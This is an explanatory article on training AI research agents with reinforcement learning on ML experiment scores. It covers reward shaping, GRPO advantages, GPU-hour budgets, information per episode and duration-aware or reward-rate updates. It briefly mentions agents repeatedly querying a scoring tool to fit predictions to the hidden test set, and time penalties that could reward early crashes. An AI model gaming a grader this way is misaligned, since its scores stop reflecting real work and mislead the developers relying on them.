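# Cost, latency and credit assignment when AI research agents are rewarded with the results of ML experiments

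## What it means to reward a research agent with an experimental result

An AI research agent is a language model that does empirical research by writing code, running it, reading the output and deciding what to try next. In machine learning, an experiment usually means training a model and measuring how well it does on data it has never seen. A developer can use the resulting numerical score as a reward to train the agent through reinforcement learning, which makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers already train language models this way on mathematics problems with known answers and on programming tasks with unit tests (short automatic checks that code does what it should). An experiment usually takes much longer than checking an answer or running unit tests, and its result tends to come after a longer chain of choices.

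### One episode

An *episode* is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from the prompt to the final score. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of small tasks for such episodes. In one of them, the agent has to build a classifier of road damage. The data are 147 artificial images of road surfaces, blurred as if taken from a moving vehicle. The score is macro-F1, which averages the classifier's scores on each class, so a rare kind of damage counts as much as the very common label "intact".

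The agent reads the task description and inspects the data folder. It then writes a Python script that trains a model and saves predictions for the test images. A tool runs the script and returns its output, or the error message if it crashed. The agent reads this log, changes the script and runs it again, for up to twenty turns in all. It can also call a scoring tool on its saved predictions and keep refining if the grade is low. Once the agent submits, an evaluation program compares the predictions with labels that are not in the task's public files. On the road task, a macro-F1 of 0.55 earns a "silver" and 0.68 a "gold", names taken from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions.

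The test labels have to stay hidden because a model can memorise its training examples, score perfectly on them and still be useless on new ones. The scoring tool probably weakens this protection a little, since an agent that can request grades repeatedly can adjust its predictions to suit the test set. The *trajectory* is the record of every action the agent took and every output it saw during the episode. Each new action can depend on everything recorded so far.

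Many runs never produce a score. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a project from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University that assembled 5,758 tasks of this kind, sorts runs into six outcomes: successful completion, runtime error, missing code, missing submission, scoring failure and timeout. The reward designer has to decide what reward to assign to each of the five kinds of failure.

### From a score to a reward

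An *outcome reward* is a reward that the developer computes from the measured result of the finished experiment. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses the simplest version. The model proposes research ideas, and an automated executor turns each idea into code and runs it. For ideas about post-training (further training of an existing language model), the reward is the accuracy on validation data. Pre-training is usually measured by loss, a prediction error that should be low, so the reward for pre-training ideas is one divided by the loss. An idea whose code fails gets a reward of 0.

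*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards individual steps instead of whole episodes. An invalid action or an error receives a reward of −1. A valid action that edits no code receives 0, as does a run that exhausts the machine's resources, on the reasoning that the agent is not to blame for every external limit. A successful edit receives the change in the task's metric divided by the gap between the starting score and the best human score.

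Dividing by some such gap is common, because one task may measure accuracy and the next a loss with no upper limit. The choice of gap has consequences, though. *Frontis-MA1* rescales each score $s$ to

$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{s - b_{\text{worst}}}{b_{\text{best}} - b_{\text{worst}}},\, 0,\, 1\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $b_{\text{best}}$ and $b_{\text{worst}}$ are bounds for the task, "clip" cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that bends the scale. If the bounds come from a public leaderboard, they can be so far apart that all of the agent's programs land on nearly the same reward, even when some are clearly better than others. The project therefore sets tighter bounds from the scores that the agent has actually been reaching, and moves them as it improves.

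Experimental rewards matter for plans to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, because they are among the few training signals that need no human judgment once the scoring program exists. But they cover only the part of the work that produces a number. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp because success can be verified and experts agree about it. Drawing a conclusion about what a paper implies is fuzzy, and alignment research has an unusually large share of such work. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, but this is not available as feedback, so they measure stand-ins such as behavioural evaluations and then have to judge what the results show. An experimental reward can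 train an agent to improve the score on an evaluation, but it doesn't reward the agent for choosing the right evaluation or interpreting the result soberly.

### How the reward changes the model

The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model an action is a string of tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes. Most methods in this area use some version of the *policy-gradient update*:

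$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $s$ for the situation (everything in the trajectory so far), $a$ for the action the agent took and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability the policy gave to that action. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The *advantage* $A$ measures how much better the action or the episode did than expected. The update makes the action more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of $A$ scales the change.

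The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this rule. In the derivation, the probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and the environment's part drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on $\theta$. The update therefore does not require differentiating through the training run that the agent launched, so the experiment can be a black box that returns a number, however slow or irregular it is. Zhou and colleagues accordingly compute the update only over the tokens that the agent wrote, not the logs that it read.

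The "than expected" in the definition of advantage is there to reduce noise. One could multiply by the raw reward, and on average the update would point the same way, but individual updates would swing about wildly. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of what the policy normally earns from that situation, leaves the average update unchanged and makes it steadier. Some algorithms train a second large model just to supply the baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without one. It samples a group of episodes for the same task and scores each against the group:

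$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of episode $i$, $G$ is the number of episodes in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Every token in episode $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$.

Suppose the agent attempts the road-damage task four times, the group size Zhou and colleagues use, and the reward is the macro-F1, or 0 for a crash. The scores below are invented and have a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.257.

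| What the agent did | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version of the script crashed | 0.00 | −0.43 | −1.67 |
| Small network, default settings | 0.50 | +0.07 | +0.27 |
| Same network, extra weight on rare classes | 0.54 | +0.11 | +0.43 |
| Removed the blur before training | 0.68 | +0.25 | +0.97 |

The update makes every token of the three working episodes more likely and every token of the crashed one less likely, including the sensible lines that loaded the data. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each decision contributed to the final reward, and plain GRPO does not do this within an episode.

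If the crashed episode had instead run successfully and scored 0.52, the mean would rise to 0.56, the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.07, and the advantage of the episode that scored 0.50 would fall from +0.27 to −0.85, although nothing about that episode would have changed. An episode's advantage in GRPO depends on the other episodes in its group. If all four episodes crash, every reward equals the mean, and the group contributes nothing to learning, however much it cost to run. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the size of the training update is exactly the group's standard deviation.

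Dividing by the standard deviation is contentious. In the example, the gap between the scores 0.54 and 0.68 becomes a difference in advantage of about 0.54 when the group includes a crash and 1.98 when it does not. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this step because it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. It also criticises GRPO for dividing each answer's contribution by its length, which means that a long failure is penalised less per token than a short one. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) train research agents with the simpler advantage, reward minus group mean. According to the textbook, the drawback of omitting the division is that hard problems solved by only one or two attempts count for less, and those may be the most instructive.

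There is a further worry, which has to do with averages. The policy-gradient update raises the *expected* reward, whereas a researcher mostly cares about the best result found. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model on the measured results of its research ideas and saw the average reward go up while the best ideas got no better, because the model had settled on simple ones. The arithmetic in the table fits that outcome, though it doesn't prove the cause: a modest idea that runs earns a positive advantage whenever an ambitious one crashes beside it. *Frontis-MA1* counters this by replacing the GRPO advantage with one that compares exponentials of the rewards,

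$$A_i \approx \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{\beta r_j}} - 1$$

in which a larger $\beta$ concentrates the credit on the top of the group. With $\beta = 5$ (a value picked here for illustration) the four episodes in the table get −0.95, −0.20, +0.03 and +2.20. The mediocre run no longer profits from the crash.

### Cost, latency and sparseness

An experimental reward has three drawbacks that a unit test or a checked mathematics answer mostly lacks, and it is easy to lump them together as "expensive".

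*Cost* is the compute that a developer spends to obtain the reward. Comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution takes almost no compute. Running an experiment takes more, and Yang and colleagues explain why the total grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A server can generate text for many episodes together and share the work among them, but every candidate solution needs its own isolated environment and its own time on a graphics processor (GPU). When they replaced real execution with predicted results, the compute for training their smaller agent fell from 883 GPU-hours to 269 (a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour). High cost also limits the size of the group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, while Zhou and colleagues used four episodes, and a mean over four is a noisy baseline.

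*Latency* is the time until the score arrives. Unit tests finish in seconds, but Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 196 seconds for a single execution on ordinary Kaggle-derived tasks. An episode contains many executions, and each has to wait for the log of the previous one, so twenty executions would take over an hour.

A reward is *sparse* when many decisions share one number. In the road-damage episode, one macro-F1 score covers the choice of network, the handling of blur, the fix for a crash on the fourth turn and the decision to stop. The reward is still sparse when the agent writes its whole program in one go. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, note that a program that fails at the last step, by saving its output to the wrong place, gets the same test score as one that cannot load the data.

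Rewards in mathematics are not obviously less sparse than rewards from experiments. A checked answer also gives only one number for a long chain of reasoning, which is why *DeepSeekMath* experimented with rewards for individual steps. Experimental results can be more informative, because scores of 0.54 and 0.50 distinguish two attempts, whereas two wrong answers to an equation receive the same reward.

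Cost, latency and sparsity can vary separately. An experiment that needs twelve GPU-hours costs the same on one GPU as on twelve, if the work splits cleanly, but takes twelve hours on one and an hour on twelve. *Continually self-improving AI* ran each batch of ideas in parallel on 256 GPUs for post-training and 1,024 for pre-training. This reward is costly, but its latency is fairly modest because the whole batch takes about as long as its slowest run. It is also less sparse than the reward for a twenty-turn episode, because the policy contributes only the idea and the executor does the coding. By contrast, the tasks of Zhou and colleagues have only 50 to 200 data samples each, and an average execution takes about 14 seconds. Their reward is cheap and quick, but a single final score would have to cover up to twenty turns, so they had to add graded milestones.

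Fixing one drawback may not help with another. A laboratory with idle GPUs can shorten the wait by running episodes in parallel, but it still pays for each one. Rewarding intermediate progress (partial credit) makes the signal less sparse without making any run cheaper.

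## Counting the cost of an episode and the episodes a budget allows

A developer who wants to train on experimental results has to work out how many results the budget will buy. A training run alternates between collecting a batch of episodes and updating the model on them. If each batch holds $M$ tasks with $G$ episodes per task, and the run makes $U$ updates, then the number of episodes is $N = UMG$ and the cost is

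$$C = N\,(K g h + c_{\text{tok}} + c_{\text{judge}}) + U c_{\text{upd}} + C_{\text{idle}}$$

An episode contains $K$ executions, each occupying $g$ GPUs for $h$ hours. The other terms are the costs of generating the episode's text ($c_{\text{tok}}$), grading it with a language model if one is used ($c_{\text{judge}}$), updating the policy once ($c_{\text{upd}}$), and leaving hardware idle ($C_{\text{idle}}$).

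The product $Kgh$ varies widely between tasks. At the execution times that Zhou and colleagues measured, an episode of twenty executions on one GPU uses 0.08 GPU-hours on their small tasks and 1.09 GPU-hours on ordinary Kaggle-derived ones.

Solving for $N$ gives the number of episodes that a budget $B$ allows:

$$N = \frac{B - C_{\text{idle}}}{K g h + c_{\text{tok}} + c_{\text{judge}} + c_{\text{upd}}/(MG)}$$

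If executions are the only use of compute, the developer can run about 12,900 episodes on the small tasks or 920 on the ordinary ones with 1,000 GPU-hours. The 920 episodes make 230 groups of four, which is not many for training a language model.

### Four training runs in GPU-hours

The most compute-intensive of the four comes from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, the Stanford study in which the average reward rose but the best ideas got no better. One of its two tasks is to improve nanoGPT, a compact program for training a small language model. The executor tests each proposed change by training the model for a fixed 25 minutes on 8 GPUs, so one idea takes 8 × 25/60, or 3.3 GPU-hours. Each round used 128 ideas and took 427 GPU-hours, and 68 rounds come to 8,704 ideas and about 29,000 GPU-hours.

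That total is a ceiling, because an idea whose code crashes stops early. The study's average rewards give a rough estimate of how often this happened. A failed idea earns 0, and an idea that only matches the baseline's loss of 3.255 earns 1/3.255, or 0.307. The average reward was 0.194 at the start and 0.246 at the end. If working ideas did about as well as the baseline, about 63% of ideas ran at the start and 80% at the end. Some working ideas surely did worse than the baseline, so the true shares are probably higher. Even if crashed ideas used no GPU time, the total would still be around 20,000 GPU-hours.

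*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) used much smaller experiments. Its agent, Faraday, has to redo the experiment behind one figure of a published paper, scaled down if necessary. Each update used 80 episodes, eight for each of ten tasks. Each episode had one-seventh of an H200 data-centre GPU, so all 80 fit on twelve GPUs. The time limit per episode was 30 minutes for the first 382 of the 659 updates and an hour for the rest. If every episode ran to its limit, the 30-minute episodes used about 2,180 H200-hours and the one-hour episodes about 3,160, for a total of about 5,340.

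Yang and colleagues trained machine-learning engineering agents to write complete programs for Kaggle tasks, using a separate 3-billion-parameter model for each task. Each training run took one to three days on 8 A100s, an older type of GPU, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours. One run on each of their 12 tasks comes to between 2,300 and 6,900 A100-hours, and they ran every task three times.

Episodes take much less compute in AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps and unit tests check the final state. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) made 90 updates on it, each with 90 tasks and 32 episodes per task. These 259,200 episodes took 42 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 2,690 GPU-hours. An average episode lasted more than forty turns but used only 37 seconds of one GPU. Testing a single nanoGPT idea takes as much GPU time as 320 of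 these episodes.

| Run | One episode | GPU-hours per episode | Episodes | Total GPU-hours | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | One idea, 25 minutes on 8 GPUs | up to 3.3 | 8,704 | up to 29,000 | Experiments only |
| Faraday | One replication, up to 30 or 60 minutes on a seventh of a GPU | up to 0.07 or 0.14 | about 52,700 | up to 5,340 | The agent's workspaces only |
| Kaggle programs | One complete program | – | – | 192 to 576 per task | The whole training run |
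| AppWorld | About 42 turns of code | 0.01 | 259,200 | 2,690 | Generating text and updating the model |

A developer can convert the totals into money by multiplying them by the hourly rent of a GPU. Each dollar of hourly rent raises the cost of the nanoGPT run by up to \$29,000 and that of the AppWorld run by \$2,690. The hours are not quite interchangeable, because a newer GPU does more work in an hour and usually costs more to rent.

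### What the totals leave out

Unlike the AppWorld total, the nanoGPT total excludes the policy's computation, because the Stanford team trained its policy separately through a commercial training service. The omission makes little difference. The AppWorld run processed 3.47 billion tokens in 2,690 GPU-hours, or about 1.3 million tokens per GPU-hour. The policy writes at most about a million tokens for a round of 128 nanoGPT ideas. At the same rate, that would take roughly one GPU-hour, compared with 427 for the experiments, so generating the text faster would save almost nothing.

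A second language model turned each nanoGPT idea into code, and the cost of using it is harder to estimate. The executor requested ten candidate patches per idea and allowed up to two revisions of each, so the run made at least 87,000 calls to that model.

Faraday's GPU time is split more evenly, and on rough numbers the policy could use as much as the experiments it runs. An episode can fill a context of 128,000 tokens, so one update may use 10 million tokens, which would take about 8 GPU-hours at the AppWorld rate. Faraday also has about twice as many parameters as the AppWorld model, so 16 GPU-hours is perhaps a better guess for the upper end. The experiments take at most 11.4 H200-hours per update once the limit is an hour.

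Grading also takes GPU time. Falck and colleagues had a coding agent inspect each finished episode for up to ten minutes, with access to the same computing resources as Faraday. They took one judgment per episode until update 489 and three after that. If every judgment occupied its slice of a GPU for the full ten minutes, grading took about another 1,900 H200-hours. Faraday also delegates its programming to a commercial coding agent, so the team had to pay for that agent's tokens too. The team used a cheaper version of that agent for the first 382 updates, and cost was one reason it split training into stages.

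GPU-hours also leave out CPUs and memory. In a second experiment, Pu and colleagues trained an agent to repair software and gave each episode 2 CPUs and 6 gigabytes of memory. A batch had 64 tasks with 16 episodes each, so running them all at once would take 2,048 CPUs and about 6 terabytes of memory. The team had halved the number of episodes per task from 32 to 16 because these episodes used far more resources than the AppWorld ones.

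Idle hardware can be expensive when the batch is wide. If a developer reserves 1,024 GPUs for the nanoGPT experiments, each minute they are idle while the policy updates wastes 17 GPU-hours. At one minute per round, that adds up to about 1,160 GPU-hours over 68 rounds.

Finally, some episodes cost money but provide no training signal, or a misleading one. A server fault can end an AppWorld episode before the agent has succeeded or failed, and a reward of 0 would then punish the agent for the fault. Pu and colleagues remove such episodes before they compute the group's mean. Training runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks solved before they stabilised the server, and comparable runs reached 73 or 74% afterwards. They can't separate the effect of fewer false failures from that of fewer lost episodes, but the difference is large enough that saving money on an unreliable environment may not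 be worthwhile.

### How little one reward can tell the learner

Training takes so many episodes because each one teaches the policy very little. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares how much information a model gets from two kinds of training, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate a text, every token is a separate correction, so the information grows with the length of the text. In policy-gradient training, the model learns from an episode only through the advantage, so each episode provides a roughly constant number of bits, however long it is.

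The article applies this estimate to a run on mathematics problems. With about 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each and one bit per attempt, the model had only about 320,000 bits to absorb. If so, a very small set of parameters should be enough to store them. The company tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training an add-on of 3 million worked as well as training the full model. The result fits the argument but does not measure how many bits the model absorbed. A small add-on might also be enough because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities that the model already has.

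The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses estimates of GPT-4's size and training data to calculate that the model had about 3 bits of storage for each token it trained on. The policy wrote about 11,000 tokens in an average AppWorld episode. By this rough measure, supervised training on a text of that length could supply about 33,000 bits if the model used all its storage, while the episode's pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit.

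Even one bit is the best case. Dwarkesh's *bits per sample*, a blog post on the efficiency of reinforcement learning, points out that the most a learner can get from a pass-or-fail result depends on the pass rate $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result gives one bit of information on average when the agent passes half the time, 0.29 bits when it passes one time in twenty, and 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred. A task that the agent almost always passes is as uninformative as one it almost always fails, because the result is predictable in both cases.

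The little information that a hard task gives is also noisy. If one episode in a group of 32 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{31}$, or 5.6, and gives each of the failures −0.18. The update then depends heavily on whatever that one episode happened to contain. Often there is no success at all, and the group teaches nothing. Pu and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of $n$ independent episodes includes both a success and a failure:

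$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a task with a pass rate of 5%, the chance of at least one pass is 34% in a group of 8 episodes and 81% in a group of 32. A group of 32 takes a third of a GPU-hour if each episode uses as much compute as in AppWorld, and 107 GPU-hours if each uses as much as in nanoGPT.

Larger groups don't lower the cost per success. Four groups of 8 cost the same as one group of 32, and at this pass rate they produce 1.35 mixed groups on average, compared with 0.81 for the single group of 32. The larger group gives the developer a steadier baseline and less risk that a particular hard task yields nothing in a given round.

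A validation loss is more informative than a pass or fail, because it can distinguish a good idea from a slightly better one. How much more depends on the noise. Two runs of the same idea give slightly different losses if they start from different random numbers. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves, with spreads $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_n$, the standard formula for the information in one measurement is

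$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

A measurement carries 3.3 bits of information when results vary ten times as much between ideas as between repeated runs, and half a bit when the two spreads are equal. Whether the code ran at all can add up to one more bit, so about four bits per idea is a generous estimate.

### Information per GPU-hour

Dwarkesh multiplies the bits per sample by the number of samples per unit of computation. The AppWorld run produced 96 episodes per GPU-hour, and therefore at most 96 bits, one per episode. That limit falls to 28 bits at a pass rate of 5%, and to 8 bits at 99%, a level that the agent's reward on its training tasks eventually exceeded.

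If every idea ran for its full time, the nanoGPT run produced 0.3 ideas per GPU-hour. That is 0.3 bits per GPU-hour at one bit per idea, or 1.2 at a generous four bits. Over the whole run, the policy could have received roughly 9,000 to 35,000 bits for up to 29,000 GPU-hours. In AppWorld, the policy could have received at most 259,200 bits for less than a tenth of the computation. Faraday's workspaces fall in between, with about ten episodes per H200-hour, not counting the computation for grading and running the policy.

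A more precise reward could not close this gap. For nanoGPT to match AppWorld's best case, each idea would have to return about 320 bits, and a computer typically stores a loss in 32, many of which are noise. Dwarkesh describes two ways to improve the rate: estimate the final reward earlier, so that each sample takes less computation, or reward something easier to achieve, so that each sample carries more information. For experiments that take as much computation as nanoGPT's, the first could improve the rate much more. Partial credit might increase the information per idea a few times over, while making each experiment a hundred times smaller would give a hundred times as many results for the same computation, provided that results from small experiments are still informative about large ones. The second could matter more on a task that takes little computation and has a pass rate of 1%,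 because the reward then carries far less than one bit.

The yield also falls if the policy keeps proposing the same ideas. By the end of the nanoGPT run, 119 of the 128 ideas in a round were versions of two common ones. Those 119 experiments could use almost 400 GPU-hours, even though their results were roughly predictable from earlier rounds.

Counting bits ignores that some are more valuable than others. Dwarkesh acknowledges this when comparing reinforcement learning with pre-training, since a reward may teach a model to do a useful job while most internet text does not. One bit about whether a new training method works may be worth many bits about operating simulated apps. The counts are upper limits on what a reward can teach, and they don't measure how much the policy learned or how useful that learning was.

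An experiment can provide more information than its final score. A 25-minute training run produces a loss curve, and a crash produces an error message that may identify the faulty line. A policy-gradient update on the final score uses none of this directly. But an agent that reads its logs and revises its code, as in the road-damage task, can use it within the episode, before any update to its weights.

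## Handling experiments that take different lengths of time

The nanoGPT executor stopped every experiment after 25 minutes, so a batch of ideas finished at about the same time. In most research tasks, run times vary more. On a single Kaggle task, an agent may write one program that trains in under a second and another that takes two minutes. The developer has to decide what the rest of the system does while the slower program runs, and this decision affects which programs the agent learns to write.

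### Waiting for the slowest run

In *synchronous* training, the trainer updates the policy only when every episode in the batch has finished. All the episodes then come from the current policy, as the policy-gradient formula assumes, but machines that finish early sit idle until the slowest is done. Suppose 128 programs run on separate machines and their run times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The slowest will take about 5.4 times as long as the average, so the machines are idle more than 80% of the time.

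*Asynchronous* training removes the wait. Workers keep generating episodes while the trainer updates the policy on the finished ones. For agents that search a collection of documents, *BRACE* (2026) measured 546 seconds per update with synchronous training and 219 seconds with asynchronous.

GRPO adds a smaller barrier, because the trainer can't compute an episode's advantage until the rest of its group has finished. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this barrier by attempting each problem once and subtracting the mean reward of the batch, which is the next 128 episodes to finish. Accuracy in mathematics stayed within half a point of a comparable group-based method. With experiments, such a baseline would need scores that are comparable across tasks, because otherwise every episode on an easy task would look like a success.

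The drawback of asynchronous training is *staleness*. By the time a slow experiment finishes, the trainer may have updated the policy several times, so the score is for a decision made by an older version of the policy. The number of updates in between is the *policy lag*. Trainers usually compensate by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Hu and colleagues show that this ratio corrects for the choice of each token but not for the situations in which the old policy made those choices. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that early learning slowed as the permitted lag rose, most clearly at a lag of eight.

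Asynchronous systems such as *DORA* (2026) therefore accept an episode only if the policy that produced it is at most $K$ updates old. This rule effectively limits how long an experiment can run. If an update takes 219 seconds and $K$ is eight, any episode with an experiment longer than about 33 minutes is rejected.

The system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) throws away less. It records which version of the policy wrote each token and, if enough of the episode is fresh, ignores only the tokens from versions that are too old. But in an episode with one long experiment, those old tokens include the decision to launch it, because the agent wrote them before the wait. The trainer would then reinforce how the agent handled the result but not its decision to run the experiment.

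### A drift toward fast programs

Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained a separate small model for each Kaggle task, had a different problem. In one task, the agent had to predict whether someone who asks for a free pizza on an internet forum will get one. As training went on, the average run time of the agent's programs fell steeply. The agent settled on a logistic regression, a simple linear method, that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Slower programs could score higher. One random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, took 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

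Their explanation is that fast actions receive more updates. If the policy chooses action $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and the action takes time $\Delta t_x$, they estimate that the workers collect

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

samples of it in a period $T$. Each sample contributes $A_x \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)$ to the update, so a one-minute program would count ten times as much as an equally likely ten-minute one. Multiplying each sample's contribution by its run time cancels the $\Delta t_x$ and gives the *duration-aware* update:

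$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Delta t\, A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In practice they divide $\Delta t$ by the average run time of the batch, which stops the updates from becoming too large.

The cancellation is correct, but the estimate of $n_x$ does not describe a worker that draws a new action whenever it finishes the last one. Such a worker completes everything it draws, and it draws $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$. A slow action occupies the worker for longer, but this delays whatever comes next, fast or slow. Since the average action lasts $\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta t_a$, the count over a long period is

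$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta t_a}$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so the worker completes actions in proportion to their probability. If one-minute and ten-minute programs are equally likely, it completes about ten of each in 110 minutes. The original formula predicts 55 fast ones and 5.5 slow ones, which would be right if $\pi(x)$ were the share of the worker's *time* spent on $x$ instead of the share of its choices. This kind of worker introduces no bias to correct, so the duration-aware update gives the ten-minute program ten times the relative weight it should have.

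The original formula does fit a system that reserves workers for each task. There, a one-minute task returns ten results in the time a ten-minute task returns one, and weighting by run time corrects this imbalance. But the imbalance is between tasks, and Yang and colleagues trained on one task at a time.

### Where the bias comes from

Asynchronous systems can still favour fast runs, partly because their results arrive first. Suppose 100 workers start at the same moment and choose between the same two programs. In the first ten minutes they return about 100 fast results and no slow ones. If the trainer updates the policy after every 32 results, it makes three updates on fast programs alone before the first slow score arrives. The Solar Open 2 team noticed this bias at the start of training. They fill a buffer with several batches' worth of episodes before the first update, sort the episodes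 by length, and draw each batch evenly from across the sorted list.

The bias returns at every update if the trainer closes each batch early. Yang and colleagues' algorithm launches more programs than it needs and updates on the first 128 to finish. If it launched 256 and half were slow, the slow half might never enter a batch. Weighting by run time can't correct this, because the batch would contain no slow programs to weight. The same is true of experiments that always exceed a time limit or the maximum lag.

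In principle, the trainer should divide each sample's contribution by the probability that a run of that kind reaches the trainer. Multiplying the contribution by run time does this only if that probability is inversely proportional to run time. It overcorrects when all the slow runs eventually arrive, and undercorrects when a cut-off removes nearly all of them.

Weighting by duration also upsets the balance between positive and negative advantages. If the baseline is the batch mean, advantages average zero before weighting and $\text{Cov}(r, \Delta t)/\overline{\Delta t}$ after it, which is the covariance of reward and run time divided by the mean run time. This average is negative if the longest runs tend to be failures, and runs that time out are failures of the maximum length. Hu and colleagues derive the same expression for trainers that give longer texts more weight. When they tried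 such weighting, responses grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit.

The penalty for failure, rather than sampling, may explain part of the collapse on the pizza task. A program that failed outright earned −10, and simple programs probably fail less often. If the logistic regression always works and earns 0.64, a slower program that earns 0.66 when it works has a lower expected reward once it fails more than about once in 500 runs. An agent that maximises expected reward would then choose the logistic regression even if every run reached the trainer.

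### What the duration-aware agent achieved

Yang and colleagues took their 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions, and trained the model Qwen2.5-3B on each. They chose tasks for which the untrained model could write at least one valid program in 128 attempts. They compared its scores with those of much larger models running in AIDE, a program that has a model search a tree of candidate solutions. One of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 24 hours per task.

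The trained model did better than Claude by 22% on average and had the best score of all the models on 8 of the 12 tasks, but the gap varied a lot between tasks. On leaf classification its error was 0.124, against Claude's 0.436. Claude did better at matching phrases from patents, scoring 0.805 against 0.527. On the pizza task the trained model scored 0.663 and Claude scored 0.627, slightly below the logistic regression's 0.64.

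The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because its figure comes from the best of 128 final programs, chosen by the same grader that supplied the training reward. Yang and colleagues add the condition "when given enough compute" in the abstract of the conference version.

The 22% also reflects more than duration weighting. The agent earned partial credit through inserted print statements, and half of its prompts asked it to improve an earlier program, which raised scores by 8% on average. The ablation for duration weighting compares run times with and without it. Without the weighting, the agent quickly converged on linear logistic regression, whereas with it the agent found gradient boosting, a slower tree-based method that scored higher. Average run time still tended to fall during training with the weighting, as one would expect if early batch closing or the penalty for failure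 were partly responsible.

### Making time a cost

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, treat a long run time as something the agent should pay for. Their objective is the *reward rate*, the expected reward divided by the expected duration $\delta$:

$$\rho(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\mathbb{E}[\delta]}$$

When the agent writes one program per episode, the gradient follows from the quotient rule:

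$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[r] - \rho\,\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\delta]}{\mathbb{E}[\delta]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \rho\,\delta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[\delta]}$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so the trainer can drop it. What remains is an ordinary policy gradient in which the *relative reward*

$$\tilde r = r - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

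replaces the reward. The estimated rate $\hat\rho$ is a price for time: a run has to earn more than the agent would normally have earned in the same number of minutes.

The best achievable rate is unknown at the start, but repeated guesses can find it. Suppose the agent can choose between a ten-minute run that scores 0.8 and a one-minute run that scores 0.7. With a first guess of zero, the slow run looks better, and choosing it earns 0.08 per minute. With 0.08 as the next guess, the slow run's relative reward is 0 and the fast run's is 0.62, so the agent switches to the fast run, which earns 0.7 per minute. The fast run is still better at a rate of 0.7, so the search stops. Tian and Yang prove that this procedure, known as Dinkelbach's method, finds the best rate in a finite number of steps if each estimate is exact, and ends up in a band around it if the estimates are off by a limited factor.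 Their trainer estimates the rate from stored results of earlier programs and takes the 95th percentile of the plausible values, so it deducts a lot for each minute a run takes.

Penalizing experiments for the time they take can favor programs that crash early. If a crash earned a reward of 0, a program that failed on its first line would incur almost no time penalty and could score higher than a completed run whose relative reward was negative. Tian and Yang prevent this by giving every failure a reward of −10 and penalizing it as if it had run for the full time limit.

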